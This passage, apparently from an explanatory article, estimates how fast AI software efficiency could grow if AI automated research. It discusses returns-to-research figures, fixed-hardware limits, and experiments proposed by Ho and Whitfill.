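These limits still don't cap progress at the growth rate of GDP. In the slow case from before, money for computing grows 3% a year and chips improve 5%, so computing power grows 8%. Suppose AI does the research, labour is raised to the power 1/3, and r is 1. The labour supply grows with both computing power and software efficiency, so research input grows at 8% plus a third of g_A, the growth rate of software efficiency. Setting this equal to g_A gives 12% a year. Progress doesn't accelerate in this case, but software alone improves four times as fast as the economy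 grows.

### Gains that depend on ever larger training runs

An acceleration driven by software alone holds hardware constant, so it can't include gains that appear only in larger training runs. In the retraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, only about 2.6-fold of the efficiency gain they found between 2012 and 2023 didn't depend on larger runs. If only that part counted, efficiency would have grown at 0.09 a year, and r would be about 0.1. Tests on small models of fixed size suggest growth of 0.45 to 0.48 a year. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for research input, that gives an r of 0.5 to 0.6, which is still well below 1.

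The figure of 0.1 is too pessimistic, though, because it excludes the gain from the transformer, which multiplied efficiency by several hundred at the scale of 2023. A company with large but fixed hardware would get the full benefit of the next invention of that size at once. It would lose only the extra advantage that an old invention gains each time training runs grow. Growth would then depend on how often such inventions come along, and the experiments found only two in eleven years, the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data.

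A related problem affects Tadepalli's main source, which measures the falling cost of running models. Developers lowered that cost partly by training small models for longer, which they could do because their supply of computing power was growing. With fixed hardware, they would have to take the extra computation from something else. More efficient training could free some of it, but Tadepalli's ratio can't separate the effects of software from those of hardware, since it comes from years in which both improved.

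Ho and Whitfill think that experiments would settle more of this question than further analysis of past trends. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers, and testing which improvements found on small models still work on larger ones. Running the second test at the largest scale would take as much computing power as a leading training run, and very few organisations have that much.
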